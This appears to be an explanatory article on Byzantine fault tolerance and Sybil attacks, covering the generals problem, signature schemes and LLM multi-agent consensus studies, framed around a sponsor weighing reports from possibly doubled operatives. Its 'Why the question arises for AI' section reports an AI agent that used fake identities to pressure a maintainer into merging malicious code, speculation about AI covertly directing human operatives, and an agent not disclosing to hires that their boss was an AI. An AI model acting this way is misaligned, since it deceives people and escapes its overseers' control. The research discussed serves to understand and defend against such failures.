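# Byzantine fault tolerance and Sybil attacks as models of corrupted reporting networks

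## The problem of relying on reporters who may be corrupt

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working correctly while some of its parts behave arbitrarily, including by lying. The idea comes from distributed computing, the study of separate computers that cooperate by exchanging messages, and is named after a puzzle about generals, some of whom are traitors. In a Sybil attack, a term from the same field, one party presents many identities that others take for independent ones. Both ideas apply to anyone who learns about distant events only from what others report.

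For example, a sponsor, meaning a party that directs other people and relies on their reports, might want to know whether a building in another city has guards tonight. The sponsor cannot go and look, so it asks seven people there. Four say no and three say yes.

Whether the sponsor can trust a four-to-three majority for "no" depends on facts that the answers do not contain, starting with how many of the seven might report falsely. Suppose that all seven looked and could see. The building either has guards or it doesn't, so one camp is wrong and at least three reports are false. If the sponsor has good reason to think that no more than three of the seven would report falsely, it can conclude that the building has no guards, because the four "no" reports cannot all be false. If as many as four might report falsely, either camp could be wrong, and the count does not settle the question. If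 the sponsor had been sure that at most two would, the split shows that it was wrong about its own people.

The sponsor also has to know whether the bad reports are related. If nobody lies and each person independently gets it wrong one time in five, the majority of the seven has only about a 3% chance of being wrong before anyone answers. If four then say no and three say yes, three of the noes cancel the three yeses, and a sponsor who started at even odds should be 80% confident that there are no guards, the same as after a single "no" from one person. But if one opponent controls four of the seven, the opponent chooses what all four say and can make the majority wrong at will.

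The seven reporters may also not be independent. The four who said no may all have asked the same doorman. They may be real people who answer to one party, a condition called common control, or one person writing under four names. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur distinguishes an entity, which is a real actor, from an identity, the name or account under which an actor appears. Someone with no direct physical knowledge of remote parties sees only identities, and the sponsor has so far counted only identities.

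### Mistaken, silent, fabricating and doubled reporters

In the models that follow, a reporter is any source of reports, whether a computer, a sensor, a worker, or an operative (a person who acts and reports for a sponsor). Reporters can become unreliable in ways that look similar on the surface but differ greatly in what the person knows and wants.

A mistaken reporter believes the report and wants the sponsor to succeed. For example, the reporter may have seen no guard because the guard had stepped inside for a few minutes. Nobody chose the error to mislead the sponsor on the question that matters most, and a second look may well correct it. Several reporters can still make the same mistake if they all walked past at the same hour.

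A reporter who sends nothing may know exactly what stands outside the building, and may be frightened, under arrest, dead or merely late. The sponsor cannot tell which, but computer scientists treat silence as a separate kind of failure because it can at least be detected. *AMECOS* (2024), which presents a formal framework for describing concurrent programs, classes missing events as omission faults, and a crash as the special case in which nothing more happens after a certain point. *SafeMPI*, which presents a design for catching errors in clusters of computers, notes that other machines easily detect one that has stopped producing output, whereas a machine with a Byzantine fault (a failure in which a component may do anything) will usually keep giving answers, but wrong ones.

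Noticing that a report is missing requires knowing when it was due. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) assume that the absence of a message can be detected, and they have their generals retreat by default when no order arrives. A sponsor whose people report when they safely can has no set time after which to count a report as missing. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists timing faults, in which a component reacts too early or too late, separately from crashes and omissions.

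A fabricator invents reports for personal gain, under no one's direction, typically without having been near the building. The fabricator wants the next payment, so the best report is one that sounds likely and gives nobody a reason to check. The fabricator has no stake in the sponsor being wrong, and one who guesses "no guards" about an unguarded building has sent a true report. Two fabricators who have never met can also agree, because both choose the most plausible story.

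A doubled operative appears to serve the sponsor but is controlled by the sponsor's opponent. The operative may be willing or acting under threat, so the opponent's knowledge and goals are what matter. The opponent may know for certain whether the building has guards because it posted them, and it knows what its other doubled operatives have said. It wants the sponsor to hold a particular false belief at a particular moment. Until then, the truth is often useful to it, because accurate reports on small matters make the sponsor more likely to believe the important false one. A doubled operative can therefore have a better record than a loyal one with poor eyesight. A fabricator would struggle to achieve this without access to the truth.

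Most of the theory puts everyone who sends a false report into a single category. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* notes that a Byzantine fault may be malevolent or may result from a temporary malfunction. Some engineers separate the two. *Decentralized Validation for Non-malicious Arbitrary Fault Tolerance in Paxos* (2020), which concerns a well-known family of protocols for getting computers to agree, defines "malicious" faults as arbitrary behaviour that a hostile agent causes on purpose, and aims to tolerate only the non-malicious kind. This appeals to engineers because full Byzantine protection slows a system down, but it requires assuming that only the system's own processes can create valid messages, so that no hostile agent can interact with them. A sponsor who suspects that some operatives are double agents cannot make that assumption.

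### The right answer, one honest reporter, or every dishonest one

Suppose that all seven people had said no. If at most three would report falsely, the sponsor can be certain the answer is no, but it has learned nothing about who is loyal. Three of the seven may be doubled operatives who told the truth this time because it suited the opponent.

Getting the right answer and finding every dishonest reporter are therefore separate goals, and a method that achieves the first may do nothing for the second. Conversely, a sponsor could obtain a complete list of its doubled operatives and still not know about the guards, because none of the loyal ones had seen the building.

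Another goal is to find one honest reporter. This can be far more useful than getting one right answer, because the sponsor can put all its later questions to that person. But the sponsor still won't know which of the other six are honest, and even an honest reporter can make a simple mistake.

Finding every dishonest reporter is the most ambitious of these aims. But if a doubled operative has so far told only the truth, in the way a loyal one would have, the sponsor cannot tell the two apart by comparing their reports. The sponsor would need some other kind of evidence or would have to wait until the operative lies.

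People who borrow results from computing often confuse agreeing on a plan despite traitors with identifying the traitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* requires only that the loyal generals settle on the same plan and that a few traitors cannot push them into a bad one. It does not define a bad plan. Its example of a robust method is a majority vote among the generals' opinions, on the ground that a few traitors can swing the vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could count as bad. That is reasonable for opinions about whether to attack, but much less reassuring for guards, where an even split among loyal people means that half of them are mistaken and a swung vote can send someone through the wrong door.

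*A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* states that, under the Byzantine model, working machines cannot automatically detect that any others have failed, and even if they know that some have, they do not know which.

### What a guarantee covers

In the formal results, n is the number of reporters, seven in the example, and f is the number of faulty ones (Lamport and colleagues write m for their traitors). The reader is the single party that collects the reports and decides what to believe. Engineers call this party a fusion centre, and in the example it is the sponsor. "Faulty" is a mild word for a traitor, and Douceur remarks that "honest" and "deceptive" might suit better than the standard "correct" and "faulty", but "faulty" has the advantage of also covering reporters who are mistaken.

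In most results, f is the largest number of faulty reporters that the method can tolerate. The actual number is unknown.

Under a worst-case guarantee, the reader will reach its goal no matter which f of the n reporters are faulty or what those f choose to send. A single possible case in which the reader fails breaks the guarantee, however unlikely that case is. In the example, the rule "believe the majority" has this guarantee when f is three and everyone else sees correctly, but not when f is four, even if four liars have never appeared together.

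A probability of error, unlike a worst-case guarantee, is the chance that the reader's conclusion is wrong under a stated assumption about how reports go wrong. The 3% above was a probability of error, and it depended entirely on the assumption that the seven people made their mistakes independently. To rely on a worst-case guarantee, the sponsor needs a believable limit on the number of bad reporters, whereas a probability of error requires a believable account of how they behave. The seven answers can show that a limit is too low, as the split did for the sponsor who expected at most two false reports, but they cannot show that a limit is correct.

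Computer scientists usually prove their guarantees against a liar who coordinates with every other liar and knows the protocol, the fixed procedure by which reporters send messages and the reader decides. Lamport and colleagues, whose work began the subject, assumed that traitors "may do anything they wish". This can seem excessive, because they wanted to make computers reliable, and a failed component that sends conflicting information to different parts of a machine does not intend to deceive.

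The main reason to plan for the best possible liar is that a method that survives one also survives clumsy liars, mistaken reporters and, if the reader has a rule for missing reports, silent ones. The designer therefore need not guess in advance how reporters will fail. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to an opponent who adapts. If a sponsor ignores a trick because it seems too rare, an opponent who learns this has every reason to try it. The opponent may well learn it, since a doubled operative has received the sponsor's instructions and exposes at least that operative's share of the procedure.

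Intuition is also unusually unreliable in this area. After giving an informal argument, Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of it. They say they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and that they know of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning is more likely to go wrong.

Even this liar has limits that are easy to miss. In the basic version of the generals' problem, every message arrives intact and the receiver knows who sent it, so a traitor can lie freely but cannot tamper with messages between two other generals. Douceur lets faulty entities do anything within explicit limits on their resources, but he deliberately restricts them further by assuming that messages between correct parties always get through. He can do this because his results concern what defenders cannot do, and a defence that fails against a restricted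 attacker will also fail against an unrestricted one. A proof that a defence works must instead assume a liar at least as capable as any the sponsor will meet.

Worst-case analysis is pessimistic. A network can fail a worst-case test and still serve its sponsor well for years if its only bad reporters are two fabricators who do not know of each other and so cannot coordinate their reports.

### Why the question arises for AI

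An AI system without a body is in the sponsor's position from the start. It can learn whether a distant building has guards only through instruments, such as cameras, or through people, because it cannot walk over to look.

Both routes are already used openly. Andon Labs, a startup that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to open a shop in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna runs the shop through security cameras, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Fortune (2026) reported that it hired two full-time workers for what it cannot do itself. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna did not tell them in their interviews that their only boss would be an AI. This is a controlled experiment, though, in which Andon Labs formally employs the workers, guarantees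 their pay and steps in when needed.

Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent that hires people can use their senses as well as their hands. In one of his examples, an agent asks a worker to check whether some food smells bad before it is delivered. The agent can't check the worker's answer by smelling the food itself. Similar requests appear on RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can hire people. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) classed 12 of the 303 tasks they collected there as reconnaissance or verification.

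The threat of an AI secretly directing human operatives against the wishes of the people responsible for it is hypothetical, and there appears to be no documented case as of December 2026. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, suggests that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and have them rent property and servers. Karnofsky calls the appendix that works out the details "necessarily speculative". Krook likewise says that agents will soon be able to become AI masterminds. Mehta and Deshkumar did find tasks that an agent might have posted without its owner's approval, but they could not rule out a human behind those accounts.

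In the nearest real incident, the roles were reversed. An AI agent with no operatives posed as several people, and humans had to judge how far to trust them. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. An agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but a human maintainer caught the code and refused it.

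## How many traitors a group can survive when its members must agree

The first proofs about how many liars a group can survive concerned computers. A machine that must not fail, such as an aircraft's flight computer, may have several processors that do the same calculation and vote on the result. Before they vote, they must agree on the inputs, such as the time or the reading of a sensor that gives each processor a slightly different number. If all the processors work, they can swap their numbers and take an average. But a faulty processor might send different numbers to different neighbours, which would then calculate different averages.

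In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) worked out when sound processors can agree despite faulty ones. They considered n processors, at most m of them faulty, each with a private value such as its clock time. By exchanging messages, each sound processor must build a list with one entry for every processor in the group. The sound processors' lists must be identical and must give each sound processor's true value, but the entries for faulty processors can be anything. Pease and colleagues called this interactive consistency, and noted that a procedure can achieve it without revealing which processors are faulty.

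It takes four processors to reach agreement when one of them may be faulty. Before the paper by Pease and colleagues, people generally assumed that three were enough, according to Lamport's later notes on it.

### The commander and the lieutenants

Lamport thought the problem deserved more attention. He had noticed that a puzzle about philosophers around a dinner table had become famous largely because it was a good story, so he made up a story about generals. The generals were Albanian at first, because Albania was then so closed that he expected no Albanian to object. In his notes on the generals paper, Lamport credits a colleague, Jack Goldberg, with pointing out that Albanians also lived outside Albania.

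In the version that Lamport and colleagues published, a commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and any of these n generals may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

When the commander is a traitor, only the first condition matters, and the loyal lieutenants may take any action as long as they all take the same one. If every general has an opinion to share, the group runs the procedure n times, with a different general as commander each time, and the loyal generals all end up with the same list of opinions.

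The generals communicate only by messenger, under three assumptions: every message arrives intact, the receiver knows who sent it, and the receiver can tell when a message has failed to come. In a real system, a broken line between two processors looks the same as a fault in one of them, so it counts toward the m faults the system can tolerate. Identifying the sender requires fixed lines between processors or signatures, and noticing a missing message requires a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. Lamport and colleagues report that without such clocks, or something equivalent, no method works even against traitors who only stay silent.

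A message is called "oral" when the sender controls everything in it, so a lieutenant who passes on what the commander said can misquote the commander.

### Why three generals cannot survive one traitor

Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 now has two conflicting messages. Because the commander is loyal, the second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

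Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Both lieutenants are loyal and truthfully tell each other what they heard. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, so must attack again. Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "the commander told me to attack" from Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 2 would get the same messages if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which violates the first condition.

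Lamport and colleagues warn their readers to distrust this informal argument, and it does have a gap, because the lieutenants might keep talking. Lieutenant 1 could ask the commander to confirm the order, or ask Lieutenant 2 to repeat exactly what the commander said, and the liar might slip up.

The proof by Pease and colleagues closes this gap, because it allows any number of rounds of messages, even infinitely many. They split the processors into three camps, A, B and C, and construct three possible histories:

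- In the first history, camp B is lying, and the members of C really hold the value v.
- In the second, camp A is lying, and the members of C really hold a different value, w.
- In the third, camp C is lying. It treats A exactly as it would in the first history, and treats B exactly as it would in the second.

Pease and colleagues specify every message, round by round, so that in the third history A receives the same messages as in the first, and B receives the same messages as in the second. A therefore has to record v for the members of C, as it must in the first history, and B has to record w. But A and B are both honest in the third history, so they are supposed to agree. Further questions don't help, because the liar can always give A answers that fit the first history and B answers that fit the second.

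The three camps can have up to m members each, so this proof covers every group of 3m or fewer. Lamport and colleagues get from three generals to larger groups in another way, by having each general play several parts. Suppose that someone had a method by which six generals could survive two traitors. Three generals could then borrow it: the commander plays the commander and one lieutenant of the larger army, and each of the two lieutenants plays two of its other lieutenants. If one of the three real generals is a traitor, at most two of the six imaginary ones are, and the borrowed method copes with that. The loyal imaginary lieutenants all obey the same order, and the real lieutenants who play them simply do likewise. Three generals would then have survived one traitor, which is impossible, so the method for six cannot exist. (In the paper the imaginary generals are still Albanian.)

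The same reasoning works for any number of traitors. A group whose members must agree needs at least 3m + 1 members to survive m traitors, so it needs four members for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. Traitors must make up less than a third of the group.

Settling for rough agreement doesn't reduce the number of generals needed. Suppose that the loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of the time that a loyal commander gives. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals who could do this despite a traitor could also solve the original problem. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time close to one of these would follow that order. One whose time fell in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other was undecided too. Since three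 generals can't solve the original problem, they can't reach rough agreement either.

### Four generals and one traitor

A fourth general makes the problem solvable. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the order was. Each then has three versions, one direct and two second-hand, and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, or if an order never arrives, the default is to retreat.

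Suppose first that Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the loyal commander orders everyone to attack. Lieutenant 2 hears "attack" from both the commander and Lieutenant 1, so the majority is "attack" no matter what Lieutenant 3 says. The same is true for Lieutenant 1, so both loyal lieutenants obey the commander.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 but "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. All three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard.

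| | From the commander | From the other lieutenants | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |

All three attack, including the one who was told to retreat. Whatever orders the commander had sent, the three lieutenants would have ended up with the same three versions as each other and so made the same decision.

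In this second case Lieutenant 3 can work out that the commander is the traitor. If the commander were loyal, Lieutenants 1 and 2 would both be lying, and there is only one traitor. But Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", as they would if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 3 were lying. Lieutenant 3 can protest, but a traitor would protest too. The three loyal lieutenants agree on what to do, even though two of them cannot tell whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 3.

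With more than one traitor, a lieutenant also can't be sure that the others are honestly reporting what was relayed to them. The general method for m traitors is therefore recursive. Each lieutenant acts as commander and sends the order he received to the others, using the method for m − 1 traitors. If the original commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 traitors remain among at least 3m lieutenants. That is few enough for the smaller method to work, so every loyal lieutenant ends up with the same set of versions. If the original commander is loyal, most of the lieutenants are loyal too, and their truthful reports win the vote.

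The number of messages grows quickly with the number of traitors. Surviving m traitors takes m + 1 rounds of messages, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no method can guarantee success in fewer. For a single order from one commander, the last round alone takes 120 messages among seven generals, two of them traitors, and 3,024 among ten generals, three of them traitors.

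### What signatures prove

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement when one is a traitor, because a lieutenant can misquote the commander and nobody can check. Signatures prevent this. Lamport and colleagues add a fourth assumption, that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without being caught, and anyone can verify a signature.

In the earlier example, the commander orders one lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. If the orders are signed, the lieutenants can show them to each other and see that the commander signed contradictory orders, so both know that he is a traitor. They then apply a rule fixed in advance, such as "retreat if the orders conflict", and do the same thing, so a group of three generals survives one traitor.

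In the general version, every lieutenant who receives a new order signs it and passes it on, for m + 1 rounds. If the commander is a traitor, an order that arrives in the last round carries his signature and those of m lieutenants. At most m − 1 of those lieutenants can be traitors, so at least one is loyal and has already shown the order to everyone else. No loyal lieutenant can therefore be the only one to have seen an order. This works for any number of traitors, although the problem is trivial unless at least two generals are loyal. Lamport's notes give a stricter requirement of 2m + 1 processors for m faults, probably because the processors usually then vote on their outputs, and the working ones need a majority to win the vote.

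In an aircraft the signature can be simple, since it has to withstand only random malfunction. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message by a secret number, because a broken processor would be very unlikely to do this correctly by accident. Stopping an intelligent opponent from forging the signature requires real cryptography. Even then, anyone who has seen a signed message can send it again, so the messages need serial numbers.

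Lamport and colleagues assume only that a loyal general's signature can't be forged, and they allow traitors to sign for one another. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the key produced the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not whom that person serves. A doubled operative signs with a genuine key, and an opponent who captures a key can use it too, as happened with captured radio codes in the Netherlands in the Second World War. Signatures expose a traitor who sends contradictory orders to different people or misquotes a loyal colleague, but they don't help against one who signs the same false report for everyone.

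Traitors can change a group's decision even when all the signatures on it are valid. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a committee of language-model agents judges a claim and issues a certificate backed by a quorum of distinct signers. They then found a flaw in their design. Suppose that eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient evidence", and two Byzantine agents vote for "support". The vote is now tied at five each, and the published tie-break rule awards it to "support". Five signers are enough for a quorum, so the system certifies the view of the honest minority. A four-line code change fixed the flaw by making the system refuse to certify a tie.

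Xu and colleagues also tested attacks in which the traitors vote with the honest agents but corrupt the reasoning behind the verdict. A filter that used a language model to measure similarity in meaning caught at most 8% of these when set to reject 5% of honest answers. A simpler filter that compared the words themselves caught between 38% and 80%. Honest agents had explained the same verdict in such different ways that the corrupted explanations often did not stand out.

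### When some members cannot talk to each other

So far, every general can send a messenger directly to every other. In a sparser network, some messages have to pass through other members, who may be traitors.

Dolev (1982) showed in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that agreement is possible if and only if the traitors make up less than a third of the members and number less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would split the network. Surviving m traitors therefore requires a connectivity of at least 2m + 1, so a group of seven with two traitors needs a connectivity of at least five.

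If every message between two parts of the network has to pass through the same 2m members, and m of them are traitors, the traitors can change every message they carry. The receiver may then get m copies of one message and m copies of another, with no way to tell which is true. One more independent route gives the honest copies a majority.

Signatures relax this requirement as well, because a relay can refuse to carry a loyal general's message but can no longer alter it. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, the loyal generals can reach agreement as long as a chain of loyal generals links them. They explain that no weaker condition would work, because if every path between two loyal generals runs through a traitor, the traitors can cut them off from each other.

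### Language models that try to agree on a number

Several research groups have recently put language models in the generals' place. In each experiment, a program passes messages between "agents", each a language model with instructions about its role.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents about the simplest thing to agree on, a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, all the agents announce a number and a reason for it. The game ends when two-thirds of them vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The honest agents succeed if they all end with the same number and one of them started with it. No agent gains from one number over another.

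Even with no traitors, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups using the larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded 67.4% of the time, and those using the smaller one 15.8%. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Instructions warning that traitors might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, though there were none.

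Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on the larger model. A single Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. The honest agents kept adjusting their numbers until they ran out of time, and the traitors rarely got the group to settle on a bad result.

With up to three traitors, these groups were large enough to satisfy the 3m + 1 bound. They also faced a much weaker opponent than the theorem assumes. Each Byzantine agent had to send the same message to everyone, so all the honest agents saw the same numbers in every round. The honest agents failed because they improvised instead of following a shared rule. If they had all adopted the middle number on the list, for example, they would have agreed after one round, though perhaps on a number that none of them had started with.

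Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested more or less this remedy. They again asked agents to agree on a number from 0 to 50, this time using fifteen honest agents running on a small Llama model with three billion parameters. The bound allows up to seven traitors in a group with that many honest members, but agreement often failed with far fewer. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that sorts the numbers each agent receives and discards the m highest and the m lowest before the model sees them. With two traitors, and at three settings for how random the model's answers are, groups agreed in 80%, 10% and 0% of trials without the filter and in every trial with it. The unfiltered results are very noisy because each percentage comes from only ten trials, but the effect of the filter is too large to be noise.

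The filter also worked without an exact count of the traitors. When Anand and Pappas set it to discard six numbers from each end, the honest agents agreed every time, whether there were zero, two or four traitors. In a second experiment, where some agents couldn't talk to each other, agreement within the theoretical limit was common even without the filter, and the filter added little.

Both studies used small models, so their success rates are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The finding that models can have a sound method available and still not follow it is probably more durable.

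### Language models that try to solve a problem

A different set of experiments appears to show language models tolerating far more traitors than the theorem allows. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) put seven agents in networks of various shapes, made between one and six of them "malicious", and gave them ten school-level maths problems and ten questions about whether a request is safe to answer. When six of the seven agents were malicious and every agent could communicate with every other, the group still correctly answered nine of the maths problems and eight of the safety questions. Zheng and colleagues describe this as often exceeding the classical limit of one third.

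This is much less surprising given how the malicious agents were set up. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini used for the honest agents. In the prompts that Zheng and colleagues list, the agents are addressed as helpful assistants and asked to solve the problem, and none is asked to deceive. In the maths test with all seven agents connected, 62.86% of their answers were right before they exchanged any messages. Even if the one honest agent never made a mistake, the six malicious ones must have been right more than half the time. In the terms of the previous section, they were at worst mistaken reporters.

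Zheng and colleagues then proposed a method that gives more weight to agents that are more confident in their answers. In one version, each agent states its confidence. In another, a small classifier reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether the answer is right. With the classifier, the share of right answers in a fully connected group of seven rose from 14.29%, or one agent in seven, to 100%. Here the six weaker agents really were wrong every time. But the method depends on an honest reading of each agent's confidence, which a real traitor has a strong motive to falsify.

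Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, which repeated a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. On 100 harder maths problems, with all the agents connected to one another, discussion using a confidence-weighted method cut the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50%. A majority of the group ended up right on 43% of the problems.

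Lee and colleagues propose that each agent should instead use its own model to score the answers it receives, ignoring any claims about confidence. The agent discards up to a set number of answers that score worse than its own, then reconsiders. With this method, the majority was right on 80% of the same problems.

Another experiment repeated the comparison with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on problems from a mathematics competition. Three of the seven agents were adversaries, which is more than a third. The majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems when they judged answers for themselves, and on 10% when they relied on stated confidence. However, the four honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began, so the discussion made them slightly less accurate even with the better method.

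### Why these results do not conflict

In one set of experiments, a single traitor made a group of nine fail, while in the other, a group of seven withstood three or even six traitors. The results differ mainly because the agents had to agree about different things.

The answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on what anyone in the group thinks, so a capable agent can work it out alone and check a colleague's answer without trusting the colleague. If all the honest agents do this, they will reach the same correct answer with hardly any need for messages. But if the group has to agree on an arbitrary number from 0 to 50, the right number is whichever one the others settle on, and an agent can learn that only by listening to them.

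The theorem is about this second kind of question, since a lieutenant can't calculate what the commander said to someone else. A cleverer lieutenant would do no better, because he would receive the same messages whether the commander or the other lieutenant was lying.

Pease and colleagues proved that for any method used by a group of 3m or fewer, m traitors can behave in some way that defeats it. Many other ways of behaving may fail, and an experiment tries only one or a few, so a good benchmark score with more than one third traitors cannot refute the theorem. In Anand and Pappas's experiment, the filter went on working after the traitors had passed the one-third limit. They attribute this to having told the traitors to push towards the top or the bottom of the range, the values the filter removes, without telling them that the filter existed. Traitors who chose numbers from the middle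 of the honest agents' range could have got past it.

The theorem guarantees that a reliable method exists when fewer than one third of the members are traitors. A group of language models given a general instruction to cooperate may not be using such a method, so its failures below that threshold don't refute the theorem either.

A real counterexample would need a group of three in which one member holds a value that the other two cannot look up or work out, and any member can tell each of the others something different. The other two would have to agree on a value whatever the holder did, and that value would have to be correct whenever the holder was honest. None of these experiments tried this, and the proof shows that any such attempt would fail.

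### Why the one-third limit does not fit a spy network

This limit applies to members who must agree with one another, so it doesn't apply to a sponsor who collects reports and decides alone. Such a sponsor can't use it to conclude that a network is trustworthy as long as fewer than a third of its operatives are double agents.

Suppose that three operatives have all looked at the guarded building and one of them is doubled. Their sponsor can rely on the two who agree, provided that it has good reason to believe that at most one would report falsely. But three generals cannot survive one traitor, because the traitor can tell one loyal lieutenant to attack and the other to retreat. The doubled operative reports only to the sponsor, and so cannot tell two listeners different things.

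The shape of a typical network also shows how poor the fit is. If the operatives never meet and each communicates only with the sponsor, removing the sponsor cuts them all off from each other. The network's connectivity is therefore one, and under Dolev's condition it cannot survive even one traitor. That result is correct for operatives who want to agree among themselves and suspect that the sponsor might be the traitor, but it doesn't apply to a sponsor who trusts itself and wants to know about the guards.

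A group can also agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty sensor may supply meaningless values, and that their method can then guarantee only that every processor uses the same one. If a doubled operative were the commander and sent everyone the same false report about the building, the loyal members would satisfy both conditions by believing it.

The one-third limit applies when several people must act together based on what they tell one another. Four operatives who can't reach the sponsor and must decide among themselves whether to go in tonight are in the generals' position. So are several offices of one intelligence service, if each hears from the operatives separately and all must make the same move. A sponsor that reads all the reports in one place has an easier problem in this respect, but it still needs some limit on how many reports are false.

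## How many liars a single reader can survive

If at most f reporters might lie, a reader who asks n reporters the same question can trust the majority answer as long as n is at least 2f + 1. This assumes that every honest reporter knows the answer and that everyone replies. A sponsor who fears up to two liars needs five people at the guarded building. At least three of them will be honest and give the same true answer, so the liars cannot outvote them.

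Four people would not be enough. If two say that there are guards and two say that there are none, either pair could be lying. Kosut and Tong, in *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, show that no procedure can solve this problem. They consider sensors that all know the same message, and a reader who can question any of them without limit. Once half of the sensors are corrupt, they can behave exactly as honest ones would if some other message were true. The reader then gets consistent stories from two equally large groups and can only guess which is true. If more than half are corrupt, the surplus can tell the truth to keep the groups equal.

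If fewer than half of the sensors lie, the liars can do almost no damage, even if they know the procedure and coordinate in secret. In Kosut and Tong's method, the reader asks one sensor for a piece of the message and checks it with others. To keep the check short, the reader sorts all possible pieces at random into, say, a hundred numbered bins, and asks the others only for the number of the bin that holds the true piece. A false piece has a 1% chance of being in the same bin as the true one. The reader must fill the bins after receiving the piece, because a liar who knew them in advance could choose a false piece from the right bin. If most of the others don't confirm the piece, the reader rejects it and asks another sensor, so the liars can delay the message but can hardly ever get a false piece accepted.

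The number n counts only the reporters who could have seen the fact in question. Chen, Kar and Moura (2018), in *The Internet of Things*, review a general version of this condition for sensors that each measure part of a system. A central processor can identify up to s corrupted sensors if it could still work out the state of the whole system after losing any 2s sensors. Suppose two of a sponsor's seven operatives may be corrupt, and only four could see the back door. Losing those four would leave the sponsor with no view of the door, so the other three don't help.

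Detecting a lie is easier. The processor only needs to be able to work with any s sensors removed. With three people at the door and at most two liars, at least one person is honest, so any false answer will conflict with an honest one. The sponsor will know that something is wrong, but not whom to believe.

### When some reporters do not reply

Now suppose the sponsor must decide by midnight, and up to two people may not have replied by then. They might be the two liars, or they might be honest people who are late or under arrest, in which case both liars are among those who did reply.

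If two of seven people may lie or stay silent, the reader can count on five replies, of which at least three are honest. With six people, the reader can count on only four replies, and these may split two against two. In general, if up to f of n people may lie or stay silent, the reader can count on n − f replies, up to f of them false. The honest replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

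*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a system designed around this bound. The system runs a service on several computers at once, over a network where a slow computer and a dead one can look the same. The bound has the same formula as the 3m + 1 bound for generals who must agree, but here the extra reporters make up for missing replies, so the reader needs them even if each liar tells everyone the same thing.

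A sponsor with no deadline can manage with five people, at most two of them liars, if the honest ones all reply eventually. The sponsor waits until three people have given the same answer. At least one of the three must be honest, so the answer is true. But if one honest person never replies, the three matching answers may never come.

### Honest reporters who make mistakes

Real observers sometimes make mistakes, so the reader has to deal with error as well as deceit. Engineers study this problem as distributed detection. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2017), in *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks*, give the example of radios that help one another find unused frequencies by listening and reporting whether a frequency is busy. A radio might report that a free frequency is busy in order to have sole use of it.

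Two probabilities describe how accurate an honest reporter is. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the reporter says there are guards when there are. The false-alarm probability, q, is the chance that the reporter says there are guards when there are none. A useful reporter has d greater than q.

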